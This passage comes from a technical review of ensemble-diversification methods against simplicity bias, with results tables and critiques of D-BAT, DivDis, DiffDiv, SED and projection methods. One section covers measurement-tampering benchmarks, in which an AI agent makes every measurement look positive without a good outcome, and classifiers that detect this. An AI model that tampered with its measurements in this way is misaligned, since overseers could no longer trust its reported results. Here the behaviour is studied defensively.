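| ResNet-50, none | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
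| ViT, none | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ViT, MAE | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT, Dino | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 |
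| ResNet-50, labelled | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT, labelled | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

On Office-Home, the choice of pretrained network affects accuracy far more than the choice of training method. Replacing the ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled data with the transformer pretrained on labelled data raises the accuracy of ordinary training by 17.6 points, and D-BAT adds only another 3.3. DivDis does worse than ordinary training with seven of the ten networks.

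The penalties help considerably on Waterbirds, but only with some networks. With the labelled ResNet-50, which both original papers used, D-BAT and DivDis more than double the worst-group accuracy. With the labelled transformer, D-BAT still gains 24 points, but DivDis falls 10 points below ordinary training. The researchers don't explain why the same network suits one method and not the other.

Both methods did best with the same network on each dataset, but that network differed between datasets. The second-best network was 10 to 21 points behind, and on Waterbirds it differed between the two methods.

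There seems to be no easy way to predict which pretrained network will do best. The MAE transformer had the highest accuracy on ImageNet but was not the best in any of these tests. Ordinary accuracy on Waterbirds is also a poor guide: D-BAT raised the MAE transformer's accuracy from 11.9% to 55.5% but barely changed the MoCo-v2 network's. Some of the Waterbirds results varied by 10 points or more between runs, so small differences in the table mean little, though the large ones are hard to dismiss as noise.

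### When the best network depends on the unlabelled set

Different networks find different features easy to learn, so their first models can rely on different features, and images that expose one first model's mistakes may not expose another's. The researchers built an example from CIFAR-10 in which the correct label divided the ten classes into two groups of five. They also divided the images in two other ways, one that a fully connected network learns more readily and one that a ResNet-18 learns more readily. The training set contained only the roughly 12,000 images on which all three divisions agree.

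They then ran D-BAT with two unlabelled sets. In each set, the rule one network tends to learn misclassified every image, and the rule the other tends to learn misclassified half.

| Rule that is always wrong in the unlabelled set | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Swapping the unlabelled set reversed which network was better, and the worse one performed close to chance. With a transformer in place of the fully connected network, the reversal was milder (76.4% against 58.1% before the swap, 68.1% against 79.0% after). The researchers chose the rules and images to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur by accident. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

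Daniels and colleagues also found that D-BAT depends on its first model when they tested it on the standard version of Waterbirds. Its average accuracy on the birds was 60.2%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. When they trained the first model on labels for the background, D-BAT reached 89.6%. They think that without those labels, the first model used both bird and background, so training the second model to disagree with it did not make the second model rely on the bird alone.

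### Two different models can both be wrong

A pair of models can satisfy the penalty even if neither uses the intended feature. If brightness also matches the label in training and varies independently in the unlabelled set, pairing the colour model with a brightness model satisfies the DivDis penalty as well as pairing it with a shape model. Because of simplicity bias, the second model will still tend to use whichever remaining feature is easiest to learn.

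The researchers checked whether the second models had learned a regular pattern or were giving arbitrary answers. They trained two new networks, from different seeds, on a model's answers and measured how often the two agreed on new images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images like those above, the new networks agreed on 83% of images when they learned the correct labels and on 63% when the labels outside the training set were random. They agreed on 82% when they learned labels from D-BAT and 81% when they learned labels from DivDis. The D-BAT and DivDis models had therefore learned a regular pattern, but they labelled only 60.1% and 57.3% of images correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

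In the same test on Waterbirds, pretraining changed which pattern the models learned but hardly changed how regular that pattern was. With pretraining, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. Presumably a bird's features are easier to use for a network that has already learned to recognise thousands of photographed objects than for an untrained one.

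### Why more models may not help

Adding models until one of them uses shape may not work, because a flexible network's predictions outside the training set are almost unconstrained. For N unlabelled images in a two-class task, 2^N sets of predictions are possible.

For example, suppose four images have the correct labels 0, 0, 1, 1. One model predicts 0, 1, 1, 0 and another predicts 0, 1, 0, 1. Their predictions are independent, and each model predicts both classes equally often, so DivDis's penalty is zero. Yet each model labels only two images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

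Five more models could answer 1, 0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0, 0; 1, 1, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 0, 0. No two of the seven models agree on more than two images, and none is right about more than two. The researchers use the Hadamard code, a construction from coding theory, to extend this to N images and 2N − 1 models. With 1,024 images, it gives 2,047 models, no two of which agree on more than half of the images and none of which is more accurate than guessing.

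The construction works only for suitable values of N, such as powers of two. More importantly, it assumes that a model can give any set of answers, and it proves only that bad collections exist, which training might never find. The construction still rules out any guarantee based on diversity alone, so the network's inductive biases have to favour the intended feature.

Increasing the number of models from two to five made almost no difference in the experiments. These used each method's second-best pretrained network, to test whether extra models could close the gap to the best network. On Waterbirds, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, and its third, fourth and fifth scored about 45% each. On Office-Home, the best D-BAT model improved from 61.9% to 62.6%, while DivDis fell from 55.9% to 53.1%.

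DivDis got worse on Waterbirds as the number of heads grew towards 64. Early checks suggested that the penalty had stopped working properly because it averages over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, so two heads that behave alike barely affect the average. The researchers suggest penalising the most similar pair instead. They did not try D-BAT with 64 models because of the computation required.

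Despite these results, two models are not always enough. On the four-picture collages, Lee and colleagues improved the results for house numbers and garments by using four heads instead of two. Extra models appear to help only when the network can readily learn the remaining features.

### Detecting false measurements with language models

Daniels and colleagues (2025) also tried ACE and DivDis on a problem from AI safety research, in which several measurements indicate whether an AI agent achieved a good outcome. The measurements are always accurate in the training data, so "the outcome is good" and "every measurement is positive" are completely correlated. A model that learns the second will wrongly predict a good outcome if an agent tampers with the measurements to make them all positive. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four text datasets around this problem in *Benchmarks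 for Detecting Measurement Tampering*.

Daniels and colleagues used two datasets, each with a small language model: CodeGen-350M for "Diamond in a Vault" and Pythia-1B for "Generated Stories". The labelled examples came from the trusted data. The unlabelled examples came from harder cases in which the agent may have tampered, and about 10% of them were false positives. The minimum for ACE was also set to 10%, a value that a real user might not know to choose.

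The features can conflict here only when the measurements are positive but the outcome is bad, so ACE trains on that kind of conflict alone. This also lets the user choose a head without extra labels, since the user wants the one that outputs "no" on examples where the heads disagree.

Over eight runs, ACE and DivDis both separated real from false successes better than two simple baselines, and ACE did better than DivDis. But the best method was an existing one, a classifier trained to recognise when the measurements contradict one another. It scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories, where 0.5 is guessing. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault and was further behind on Generated Stories.

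The winning classifier learns from failed tampering, in which the agent altered some measurements but not all of them. ACE doesn't use the measurements on the untrusted examples, so it might be more useful against an agent whose tampering never fails in this way, but the experiment didn't include such an agent. The untrusted examples were also generally harder than the trusted ones, so a head could learn to disagree on difficult examples whether or not they involved tampering.

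## Replacing collected unlabelled data with generated or hard training examples

D-BAT, DivDis and ACE all need unlabelled examples that combine the features in new ways, and a user may not have any. Someone whose photographs show only blue round objects and red squares would have to find blue squares, and to do that they would already need to know that colour and shape are the features to separate. The chest X-ray test of DivDis also required knowing which patients had drains.

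Gradient penalties can work with the training images alone, but they may need a hundred or more models. Two later methods keep the disagreement penalty but derive its examples from the training data. DiffDiv generates new images, and Scalable Ensemble Diversification selects the training images that are hard for the models to classify.

### Generating new combinations with a diffusion model

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffDiv, which Scimeca and colleagues also presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025. DiffDiv uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to estimate the original image from a copy partly or fully covered by random noise. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise at each step.

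The procedure first trains a diffusion model on training images in which the predictive features are completely correlated, and generates 3,000 new images from it without filtering them. It then trains an ensemble of classifiers on the real, labelled images, with a penalty when their predictions agree on the generated images, which need no labels.

Scimeca and colleagues tested this on three datasets. In each, all the features listed in the table are completely correlated. ColorDSprites contains simple coloured shapes in three classes, and the other two datasets each contain photographs of faces in two classes. The last column shows how many passes over the training data the generator had been trained for when they used it.

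| Dataset | Training images | Easiest feature | Other features | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 34,998 | Colour | Size, orientation, shape | 100 |
| UTKFace | 1,634 | Ethnicity | Gender, age | 800 |
| CelebA | 2,914 | Pale skin | Oval face | 1,200 |

The generators did produce combinations that the training images lacked, such as green and white hearts for ColorDSprites and girls for UTKFace.

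### When to stop training the generator

How often this happens depends on how long the generator has trained. For ColorDSprites, Scimeca and colleagues measured the frequency with a separate, nearly perfect classifier trained on the full dataset, which includes every combination. They found three phases.

Early on, a large share of the images counted as new combinations, but the images didn't look much like the training data. That share means little because the classifier has to assign a colour, size, orientation and shape even to a blob. Each feature has three values, and only 3 of the 81 possible combinations occur in training, so random labels would count as new 96% of the time. In the middle phase, new combinations were less common but the images looked right. In the last phase, the generator reproduced the training distribution almost perfectly and produced fewer new combinations.

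The middle phase is the useful one. A real user wouldn't have a classifier trained on all the combinations to find it, so Scimeca and colleagues suggest training a collection of classifiers on images from each stage of the generator's training, then picking the stage that gives the largest increase in diversity for the smallest drop in accuracy. The choice doesn't have to be exact, since diversity was similar over a fairly wide range of stages.

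The numbers of passes in the table differ widely, but so do the dataset sizes. Multiplying passes by dataset size shows that the generators had processed about 3.5 million images for ColorDSprites, 1.3 million for UTKFace and 3.5 million for CelebA. This range might be a reasonable starting point for a generator of similar size (about 9 million weights), though three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

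Choosing the strength of the penalty is a bigger problem. Scimeca and colleagues tuned it on real images in which the features varied separately, but DiffDiv is meant for users who don't have such images.

### How many models stopped using the easiest feature

For each dataset, Scimeca and colleagues trained collections of 100 ResNet-18 networks with five different penalties. Two of these measure how far each model's output is from the collection's average output, using absolute (L1) or squared (L2) differences. The other three, which compare pairs of models, are the mutual information from DivDis, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, and a cross-entropy that depends on how much probability each model gives to the other's top answer.

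Without a penalty, all 100 models used the easiest feature. The table shows how many used a different feature with real unlabelled images and how many did with generated ones.

| Penalty | ColorDSprites: real | Generated | UTKFace: real | Generated | CelebA: real | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 4 | 29 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 9 | 11 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
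| L1 | 9 | 11 | 38 | 23 | 14 | 8 |
| L2 | 16 | 7 | 37 | 17 | 12 | 9 |

Generated images did almost as well as real ones on ColorDSprites and CelebA, but much worse on UTKFace. There, averaged over the five penalties, about 11 models used other features when trained with generated images, compared with 27 with real ones. Scimeca and colleagues describe the two sources as comparable, mainly because prediction diversity with generated images was almost always within 5% of that with real ones. But diversity is meant to get models to use other features, and on UTKFace a similar amount of it led far fewer models to do so.

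Most models kept using the easiest feature even with real images. This may not matter if the user only wants one good model, but the models that changed mostly moved to the next easiest feature. With generated images, at most 2 of the 100 ColorDSprites models used shape and at most 2 used orientation, while up to 10 used size. On UTKFace, at most one model used age.

It's also unclear how well these models used their new feature. Scimeca and colleagues tested each model on one set of images per feature, in which only that feature matched the label, and counted the model under the feature with the highest accuracy. Even a model that had learned nothing would therefore be counted under some feature. Some of the models had also become worse classifiers. With the L2 penalty and generated images, average accuracy on images like the training data fell from 100% to 76% on ColorDSprites, from 92%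 to 76% on UTKFace and from 86% to 65% on CelebA, where guessing gives 50%.

Scimeca and colleagues also report that the whole ensemble's accuracy on the harder features improved by between 0.5% and 8.2%. These gains are small partly because the ensemble averages a few models that changed with many that didn't. The accuracy of the best single model on each feature would be more informative about DiffDiv, and would allow a comparison with D-BAT and the gradient penalties.

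The size of the unlabelled set may also matter. When Scimeca and colleagues used as many real unlabelled images as training images, 24 of the UTKFace models trained with the mutual-information penalty stopped using ethnicity, compared with 6 before. On ColorDSprites, the number of models rose by 1 to 7.

### Why a generator might separate features that always occur together

A generator that had learned the training distribution perfectly would never produce a green heart if the training set contained none. The new combinations are therefore errors, and DiffDiv depends on the generator producing pairings of colour and shape that are absent from the training set while still drawing each colour and shape correctly.

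There is some reason to expect mistakes of this kind. An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), claims that diffusion models can represent several visual features independently even when they are largely correlated in training. If so, a partly trained network may have learned to draw green objects and to draw hearts before it has learned which colour goes with which shape. The network's structure probably contributes too, because the network builds an image mostly from local patterns, and the colour inside an object and the curve of its edge are different patterns.

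The generator separates colour from shape because of its own biases. The correlated images do not determine this separation, since they fit a world with one feature, "blue and round", as well as a world with two. Relying on these biases is legitimate, because the classifiers' simplicity bias also comes from the network and not the data, but it does not guarantee that the generator will separate the two features a user cares about.

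DiffDiv could fail if its generator treats two features as one, which seems more likely when the features involve the same pixels. Age and ethnicity both affect the skin in a face, for example, whereas a digit and a vehicle in a joined image are in different places. This could be why generated images did worse on UTKFace, although that dataset also had the fewest training images.

A second risk is that the generated images contain the wrong proportion of conflicts. Suppose the generator picks blue or red at random and then draws the matching shape 90% of the time. Only 300 of the 3,000 images then have conflicting features, so a penalty that pushes for disagreement on every image would mostly push the models to misclassify blue round objects and red squares. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that D-BAT and DivDis each work best with a particular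 proportion. DiffDiv doesn't let the user set this proportion directly. Training the generator for longer improves the images but lowers the share of conflicts, so a better generator is not necessarily more useful.

The third risk is that the classifiers learn to recognise generated images. A diffusion model whose training is stopped early may leave small flaws in every image it generates. Like the yellow tint in the D-BAT example, these flaws would add a lot of diversity without any model using shape. The UTKFace results show similar diversity but fewer models using a new feature, as one would expect if this happened, though they don't prove that it did.

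A generator trained on millions of other pictures might avoid the first two problems. Scimeca and colleagues cite evidence that text-guided generators can produce unlikely combinations of features, so a user could ask for blue squares. But the new combinations then come from outside the training set, and the user again has to know which features to separate.

### Disagreeing on hard training examples

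In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) aim to train diverse ensembles on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. They point out that it isn't clear how to define unlabelled images whose correlations differ from ImageNet's. Their method, SED, applies D-BAT's agreement loss to the training images instead of generating new ones.

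On its face this shouldn't work, since every model has to give the correct label for every training image. SED therefore concentrates the penalty on images that the collection gets wrong. If ℓ is the training loss of the collection's averaged prediction on an image, and m is the average of ℓ over the current batch, the image's weight is

ℓ / m²

In a batch of four images with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7, the mean loss m is 0.5. Dividing each loss by m² gives the three easy images a weight of 0.4 each and the hard one a weight of 6.8. The average weight in a batch is 1/m, so if all four losses were four times as high, the weights would be a quarter as large. Dividing by m² rather than m therefore makes the penalty weak at the start of training, when losses are high and the models have learned too little for their mistakes to be informative.

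The training loss adds the agreement loss on each image, multiplied by that image's weight and an overall strength λ. Training treats the weights as constants, so the models can't reduce the penalty just by changing which images count as hard.

Comparing every pair of models would take a lot of computation, because 5 models form 10 pairs and 50 models form 1,225. SED instead applies the penalty to one random pair per batch, which covers every pair over many batches. Rubinstein and colleagues also trained only the last two layers of a large pretrained transformer for each model, so an experiment took between 2 and 12 hours on older graphics cards with 12 GB of memory.

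With five models, a pass over the training data took 53 seconds with one pair per batch and 585 seconds with all ten. With 50 models, the available hardware could not handle all the pairs, but a pass with one pair per batch took 2,189 seconds. This is about 41 times as long as with five models, so Rubinstein and colleagues' description of the training cost as constant in the number of models is incomplete. SED did, however, make it possible to train 50 models on that hardware.

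### Results on ImageNet

The main tests used two sets of unusual images. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the averaged predictions. "Varied settings" means ordinary models that differ in training settings such as the learning rate. The models trained with D-BAT's loss or DivDis used images from ImageNet-R as their unlabelled set.

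| Collection | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 37.9 | 44.7 |
| 5 models, varied settings | 39.9 | 46.5 |
| 5 models, DivDis | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| 5 models, D-BAT's loss | 37.8 | 45.2 |
| 5 models, SED | 43.0 | 48.7 |
| 50 models, varied settings | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| 50 models, SED | 50.6 | 53.8 |

SED gave the best ensembles. An ensemble of 50 models gained almost 13 points over a single model on ImageNet-A, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by less than two points. D-BAT's loss and DivDis did worse than varying the training settings, even though they had access to unlabelled images from one of the test sets.

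When oracle selection was used to pick one of the five models instead of averaging them, SED did no better than the best of the ordinary alternatives. Its advantage therefore seems to come from averaging models that make different mistakes, not from one model that has learned a much better feature. That advantage is a good reason to use SED on ImageNet, but it is not much evidence that the method finds features the other models ignore.

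It is also unclear what makes the SED models differ. In a test with five models, Rubinstein and colleagues applied the penalty to two, three, four or all five models in each batch. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 48.1%, 47.4%, 46.8% and 44.9% respectively. With all five, SED was about as accurate as a single model. Random pairing was meant to save the computation needed to compare all the models, but here it was responsible for nearly all of the gain. Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that random pairing sometimes makes the models differ even without a penalty. Adding results for random pairs with λ set to zero to the table would show how much the disagreement itself contributes.

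How the hard images are chosen seems less important. A simpler version selected the 18,002 training images on which the pretrained network was least confident and penalised agreement only on those. It reached 48.5% on ImageNet-R, slightly more than the full method's 48.1%. With a frozen ResNet-18 in place of the transformer, SED and an ordinary ensemble both scored 20.8%, so the improvement also depends on the pretrained network.

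SED collections were also good at detecting unfamiliar images, but one of them shows the risk of treating diversity as a goal. The five models in the SED collection that best detected corrupted images gave five different answers to practically every normal ImageNet image, and the collection classified only 1.0% of these images correctly.

### Whether hard examples can separate the features

Waterbirds is a clearer test of the hard examples because Rubinstein and colleagues did not use random pairing there. They trained four models with each method and measured accuracy on the worst group.

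| Method | Best model | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| D-BAT's loss | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| DivDis | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| SED | 83.5 | 80.6 |

SED beat ordinary training by 7 points for the best model and by almost 9 for the average. It used only the training images, while the other two penalties used the validation images. DivDis still produced the best single model.

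In Waterbirds, SED can use the few training images with the wrong background. A model that relies on the background misclassifies a land bird in front of water, so the image has a high loss and a high weight. The penalty is low if one model classifies the image correctly and the other doesn't, and the training loss is lower for correct answers. One model can therefore reduce both by relying on the bird. SED uses the same exceptions as Just Train Twice, but to make the models differ from one another instead of to correct a single model.

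When colour and shape are completely correlated in the training data, no training image has a colour that indicates one class and a shape that indicates the other. A training image may still be hard, such as a red square in deep shadow, but its colour and shape both indicate class 1. The colour model and the shape model therefore agree on it, and their penalty is no lower than it would be for two colour models. The penalty can fall only if one of the models answers 0, which is wrong whichever feature is the intended one.

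The weights make this worse. A network that relies on colour soon fits every completely correlated image, so the average loss m approaches zero and the average weight 1/m grows without limit, reaching 1,000 at m = 0.001. Unless λ is extremely small, the penalty would then presumably force the models to make mistakes on the training set. This is less of a risk on ImageNet, where even a very good network gets many images wrong.

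Hard images could help if faint colour made them hard to classify. For example, if some squares were too dull a purple for a colour model to classify, the ordinary training loss would favour a model that also uses shape. But then colour wouldn't predict the label perfectly, and the dull squares would be milder exceptions to the correlation. Neither ImageNet nor Waterbirds has complete correlation, so the experiments neither contradict nor test this argument.

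DiffDiv creates images that the training set does not contain, so unlike SED, it can in principle provide blue squares when the training set has only blue round objects and red squares. This works only if the generator happens to mistakenly combine the color of one with the shape of the other.

### Disagreeing on blurred images

An easier way to make new inputs is to distort the training images. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this with satellite images of different types of land in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing*. They froze a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses, and trained five small heads on top of it. In each batch they blurred about 30% of the images and trained the heads to disagree on those while still classifying the clear images correctly. They chose blur after testing nine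 distortions on five independently trained networks, because strong blur made those networks disagree most while leaving the main colours and the layout visible. Three networks with five heads each scored 0.971 at distinguishing the familiar satellite images from aerial photographs in another dataset, where 0.5 is guessing. The same setup without the disagreement term scored 0.951, and an ordinary ensemble of five complete networks scored 0.948. The method was meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, and these scores alone don't show that any head learned a complex feature. When simple and complex features are completely correlated in the training data, blur seems unlikely to help a head learn the complex one, because a blurred red square is still red and, as far as its outline is visible, still square.

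## Removing the directions the first model used

One way to make two models differ is to withhold from the second the feature that the first relies on. For example, if the first network classifies images by colour and the second receives them without colour, the second has to fit the labels in some other way. This requires only the labelled training set, with no unlabelled images or generator. The hard part is locating the colour in the input without knowing in advance that colour is the feature to look for.

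### Projection in two dimensions

An input is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with one dimension per number. Let v be a direction, meaning a vector of length 1. The amount of an input x that lies along v is the dot product v · x. Projection onto v keeps only that part of x, and projection onto the complement keeps everything else:

Px = (v · x) v and P⊥x = x − (v · x) v

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, (x₁, x₂), and the first model uses only the direction (1, 0). The second model then receives (0, x₂), so the input (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). A direction can also combine both numbers. If the first model uses (0.6, 0.8), the input (2, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 along that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the input leaves (0.8, −0.6) for the second model. If the first model uses several perpendicular directions, P is the projection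 onto the subspace they span.

### A network that depends on one number

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a training method called OrthoP, for orthogonal projection. The paper starts with a test for simplicity bias that doesn't require named features. The test mixes two inputs x and x′ into Px + P⊥x′, where P projects onto a few directions and P⊥ projects onto the directions orthogonal to them. A network has the bias if, for some such P, it almost always gives the mixture the same label as x, and a new network trained only on P⊥x is nearly as accurate as the original. The second condition rules out data in which the other directions contain nothing useful.

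Their main theorem covers two classes, +1 and −1, and inputs of d numbers that are independent within each class. The first number is at least γ in class +1 and at most −γ in class −1, with γ ≥ 1, so a single cut on it separates the classes. No single cut on any other number does this, because each can be 0 in class −1 and either −1 or +1 in class +1. At least one of these other numbers also predicts the label perfectly, but only with more than one cut. This setup generalizes the two-coordinate data that Shah and colleagues used, and it includes complete correlation.

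The network has a single hidden layer with infinitely many units, each of which outputs max(0, z) for its weighted input z. Its weights start at a scale that lets training change the hidden units substantially, known as the rich regime. Morwani and colleagues prove that if training in infinitely small steps converges, then, apart from a constant factor and under some technical conditions, it converges to

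f(x) = max(0, 1 + γx₁) − max(0, 1 − γx₁)

The numbers x₂ to x_d do not appear, however many there are. The proof builds on an earlier result that such training ends at the classifier with the largest margin, the one whose least confident correct answer is as confident as possible. This comparison fixes the total weight, so putting any weight on the other numbers would leave less for x₁.

In the first version of the paper, Morwani and colleagues also prove that OrthoP's second network depends only on x₂ to x_d. This follows almost immediately, since removing the first direction sets x₁ to zero in every example. The proof doesn't show that the second network predicts the label well. The main theorem can't show this either, because it requires a coordinate that separates the classes with a single threshold, and no such coordinate remains after x₁ is removed.

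### Finding the directions

Real networks train for a limited time, so they only approach this solution. Morwani and colleagues find the directions a network uses by taking the singular value decomposition of its first weight matrix, which has one row per hidden unit and one column per input number. The leading singular direction is the input direction that the matrix stretches most, and its singular value is the stretching factor. The next is the direction perpendicular to the first that the matrix stretches most, and so on. If two hidden units have weights (4, 0) and (0, 1), the singular directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 4 and 1.

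The effective rank summarises how many directions matter. It is calculated by squaring the singular values, rescaling the squares to add up to 1, and taking the exponential of their entropy. For singular values of 4 and 1, the effective rank is 1.25, and it would be 2 if they were equal. In the experiments, the effective rank of the first layer fell sharply during training as a few directions came to dominate.

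OrthoP removes the leading directions from every training input, trains a second network on the modified inputs and their original labels, and averages the two networks' raw scores.

This doesn't work in the lazy regime, where the weights are initialized at a different scale and training barely changes individual weights, so the weight matrix has no small set of dominant directions. Morwani and colleagues instead keep the trained network fixed and search for a P such that the network classifies Px correctly but gives each class about the same probability on P⊥x. They also prove a version of the theorem for this regime, but only for one specific dataset.

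### Results on pretrained features

In the experiments, the networks with one hidden layer take as input the 2,048 feature values of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the directions removed are in these features, not in the pixels. Morwani and colleagues argue that pretrained networks contain many features that a classifier trained on top leaves unused. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) similarly attributes simplicity bias to the final linear layer, which fails to use the diverse features below it.

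The networks depended on very few directions. On images that combine a digit and a vehicle, they relied mainly on one direction out of 2,048. Replacing the values along the other 2,047 with those from another image left accuracy at 94.2%, while replacing the value along that one lowered it to 55.2%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the networks needed 150 directions, and replacing the values along the other 1,898 changed 13% of predictions.

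Two measures show how much the second network differs from the first. Mistake diversity is

1 − (number of images both networks get wrong) / (number of mistakes of the more accurate network)

The other measure is the correlation between the two networks' raw scores among images of the same class. The table compares OrthoP with two ordinary networks in the rich regime. Imagenette consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and its two-class version contains only tench (a fish) and English springer (a dog). Accuracy and mistake diversity are percentages.

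| Dataset | Directions removed | Accuracy: first network | Second network | Mistake diversity: ordinary pair | OrthoP pair | Correlation: ordinary pair | OrthoP pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.4 | 91.4 | 3.9 | 21.2 | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 0.993 | 0.910 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 2.9 | 14.5 | 0.997 | 0.938 |
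| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 1 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.998 | 0.787 |
| ImageNet | 150 | 72.0 | 69.6 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 0.995 | 0.925 |

OrthoP pairs are more diverse than ordinary pairs on every dataset, but the two networks in a pair are still very similar. If the second network used features unrelated to the first network's, as in the theory, the correlation within a class would be zero, whereas the lowest value in the table is 0.787.

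The result for the digit-and-vehicle images is especially discouraging. The second network is wrong about only 1% of all images. If one network relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, the second should therefore get nearly all of the first network's mistakes right, and mistake diversity should be close to 99%, but it was 5.6%. The first network makes so few mistakes that this figure is based on a handful of images, but it suggests that both networks still used the same feature. Accuracy on images with random digits would have settled this, but the main results don't include it.

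The accuracy on Waterbirds doesn't help either, because Morwani and colleagues weight the test groups by their share of the training set. A network that used only the background could therefore score about 95%.

### Why noise is a weak test

The main practical benefit claimed for OrthoP is robustness to noise. When Morwani and colleagues added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the feature values, the OrthoP ensembles lost much less accuracy than ensembles of two ordinary networks, and did about as well as ensembles trained with the gradient penalty from 2021.

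An ensemble can become more robust in this way without using a new feature. Suppose that two models each output +1 for an image, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each model's output is negative, and so wrong, 16% of the time. Noise along perpendicular directions is independent, so the average of the two outputs has a standard deviation of 0.71 and is wrong 8% of the time. Using a second direction improves the noise test result by the same amount whether the two directions show colour and shape or both show colour.

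### Repeating the removal in every layer

OrthoP finds the directions to remove in the first layer of a shallow network. Morwani and colleagues found that the effective rank of the early layers fell less in networks with more layers, so there may be no small set of directions to remove in those networks. Yunis instead removes directions from nearly all the layers, over many rounds of training.

In the first round, a network trains normally. The program then computes the singular directions of each weight matrix except the last, and stores the three leading ones for each layer as the columns of a matrix V. The second round starts again from fresh weights. Before every training step, the program replaces the gradient G of each weight matrix with

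G(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This is the projection onto the complement again. If V contains only the direction (1, 0), a row (5, 2) of the gradient becomes (0, 2), and the step can't change how the layer responds to that direction. The program applies the same projection to the weights themselves, because momentum could otherwise carry them back. At the end of the round it adds the three leading directions of the new weights to V, so the third round has six forbidden directions per layer, the fourth has nine, and so on.

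For the first layer, this is the same operation as OrthoP, because applying the weights W(I − VVᵀ) to x gives the same output as applying W to the projected input. Yunis criticises OrthoP as a naive projection that doesn't use the singular directions and is therefore easy to fool in high dimensions. That seems unfair to the rich-regime version, which does use them. The main differences are that Yunis also restricts the later layers and continues the procedure after the second network.

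### Fifty rounds on digits and vehicles

Yunis tested this on the digit-and-vehicle images without pretraining. The network had four fully connected layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer. Training ran for up to 50 rounds, each with 2,000 passes over the training data. By round 50, the restriction blocks 147 of the 256 directions entering each later hidden layer.

Yunis tested which half of the image a network used by replacing either the digit or the vehicle with one from the other class. In the first rounds, swapping the digit made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicle changed nothing. In later rounds, error after a vehicle swap rose above 60%, and error after a digit swap fell below 50%. Training error stayed near zero throughout, but error on ordinary test images rose because the networks relied on a harder feature.

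These errors also give a rough idea of how well the late networks recognised vehicles. A network that ignores the digit and recognises 65% of vehicles gives the wrong answer after 65% of vehicle swaps. So if the late networks mostly ignored the digit, they recognised between 60% and somewhat over 70% of vehicles. GoogLeNet did far better on cars and trucks alone, but small fully connected networks are much worse at classifying photographs.

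A second test trained a linear classifier to recognise the vehicle from the middle layers of five networks. It scored 65.1% with networks from early rounds and 69.3% with networks from late ones. The late figure has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so this gain is less convincing than the results of the swaps. The early figure shows that the middle layers of the early networks contained some information about the vehicle, although the networks' answers didn't depend on it.

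Two baselines failed to learn the vehicle. One treated all of a layer's weights as a single long vector and made the new gradient perpendicular to the old directions in that much larger space. Yunis suggests this restriction is too easy to satisfy. The other used Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker singular directions relatively larger updates. Networks trained with Muon for successive rounds on the same data still relied on the digit.

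### Whether a feature has its own directions

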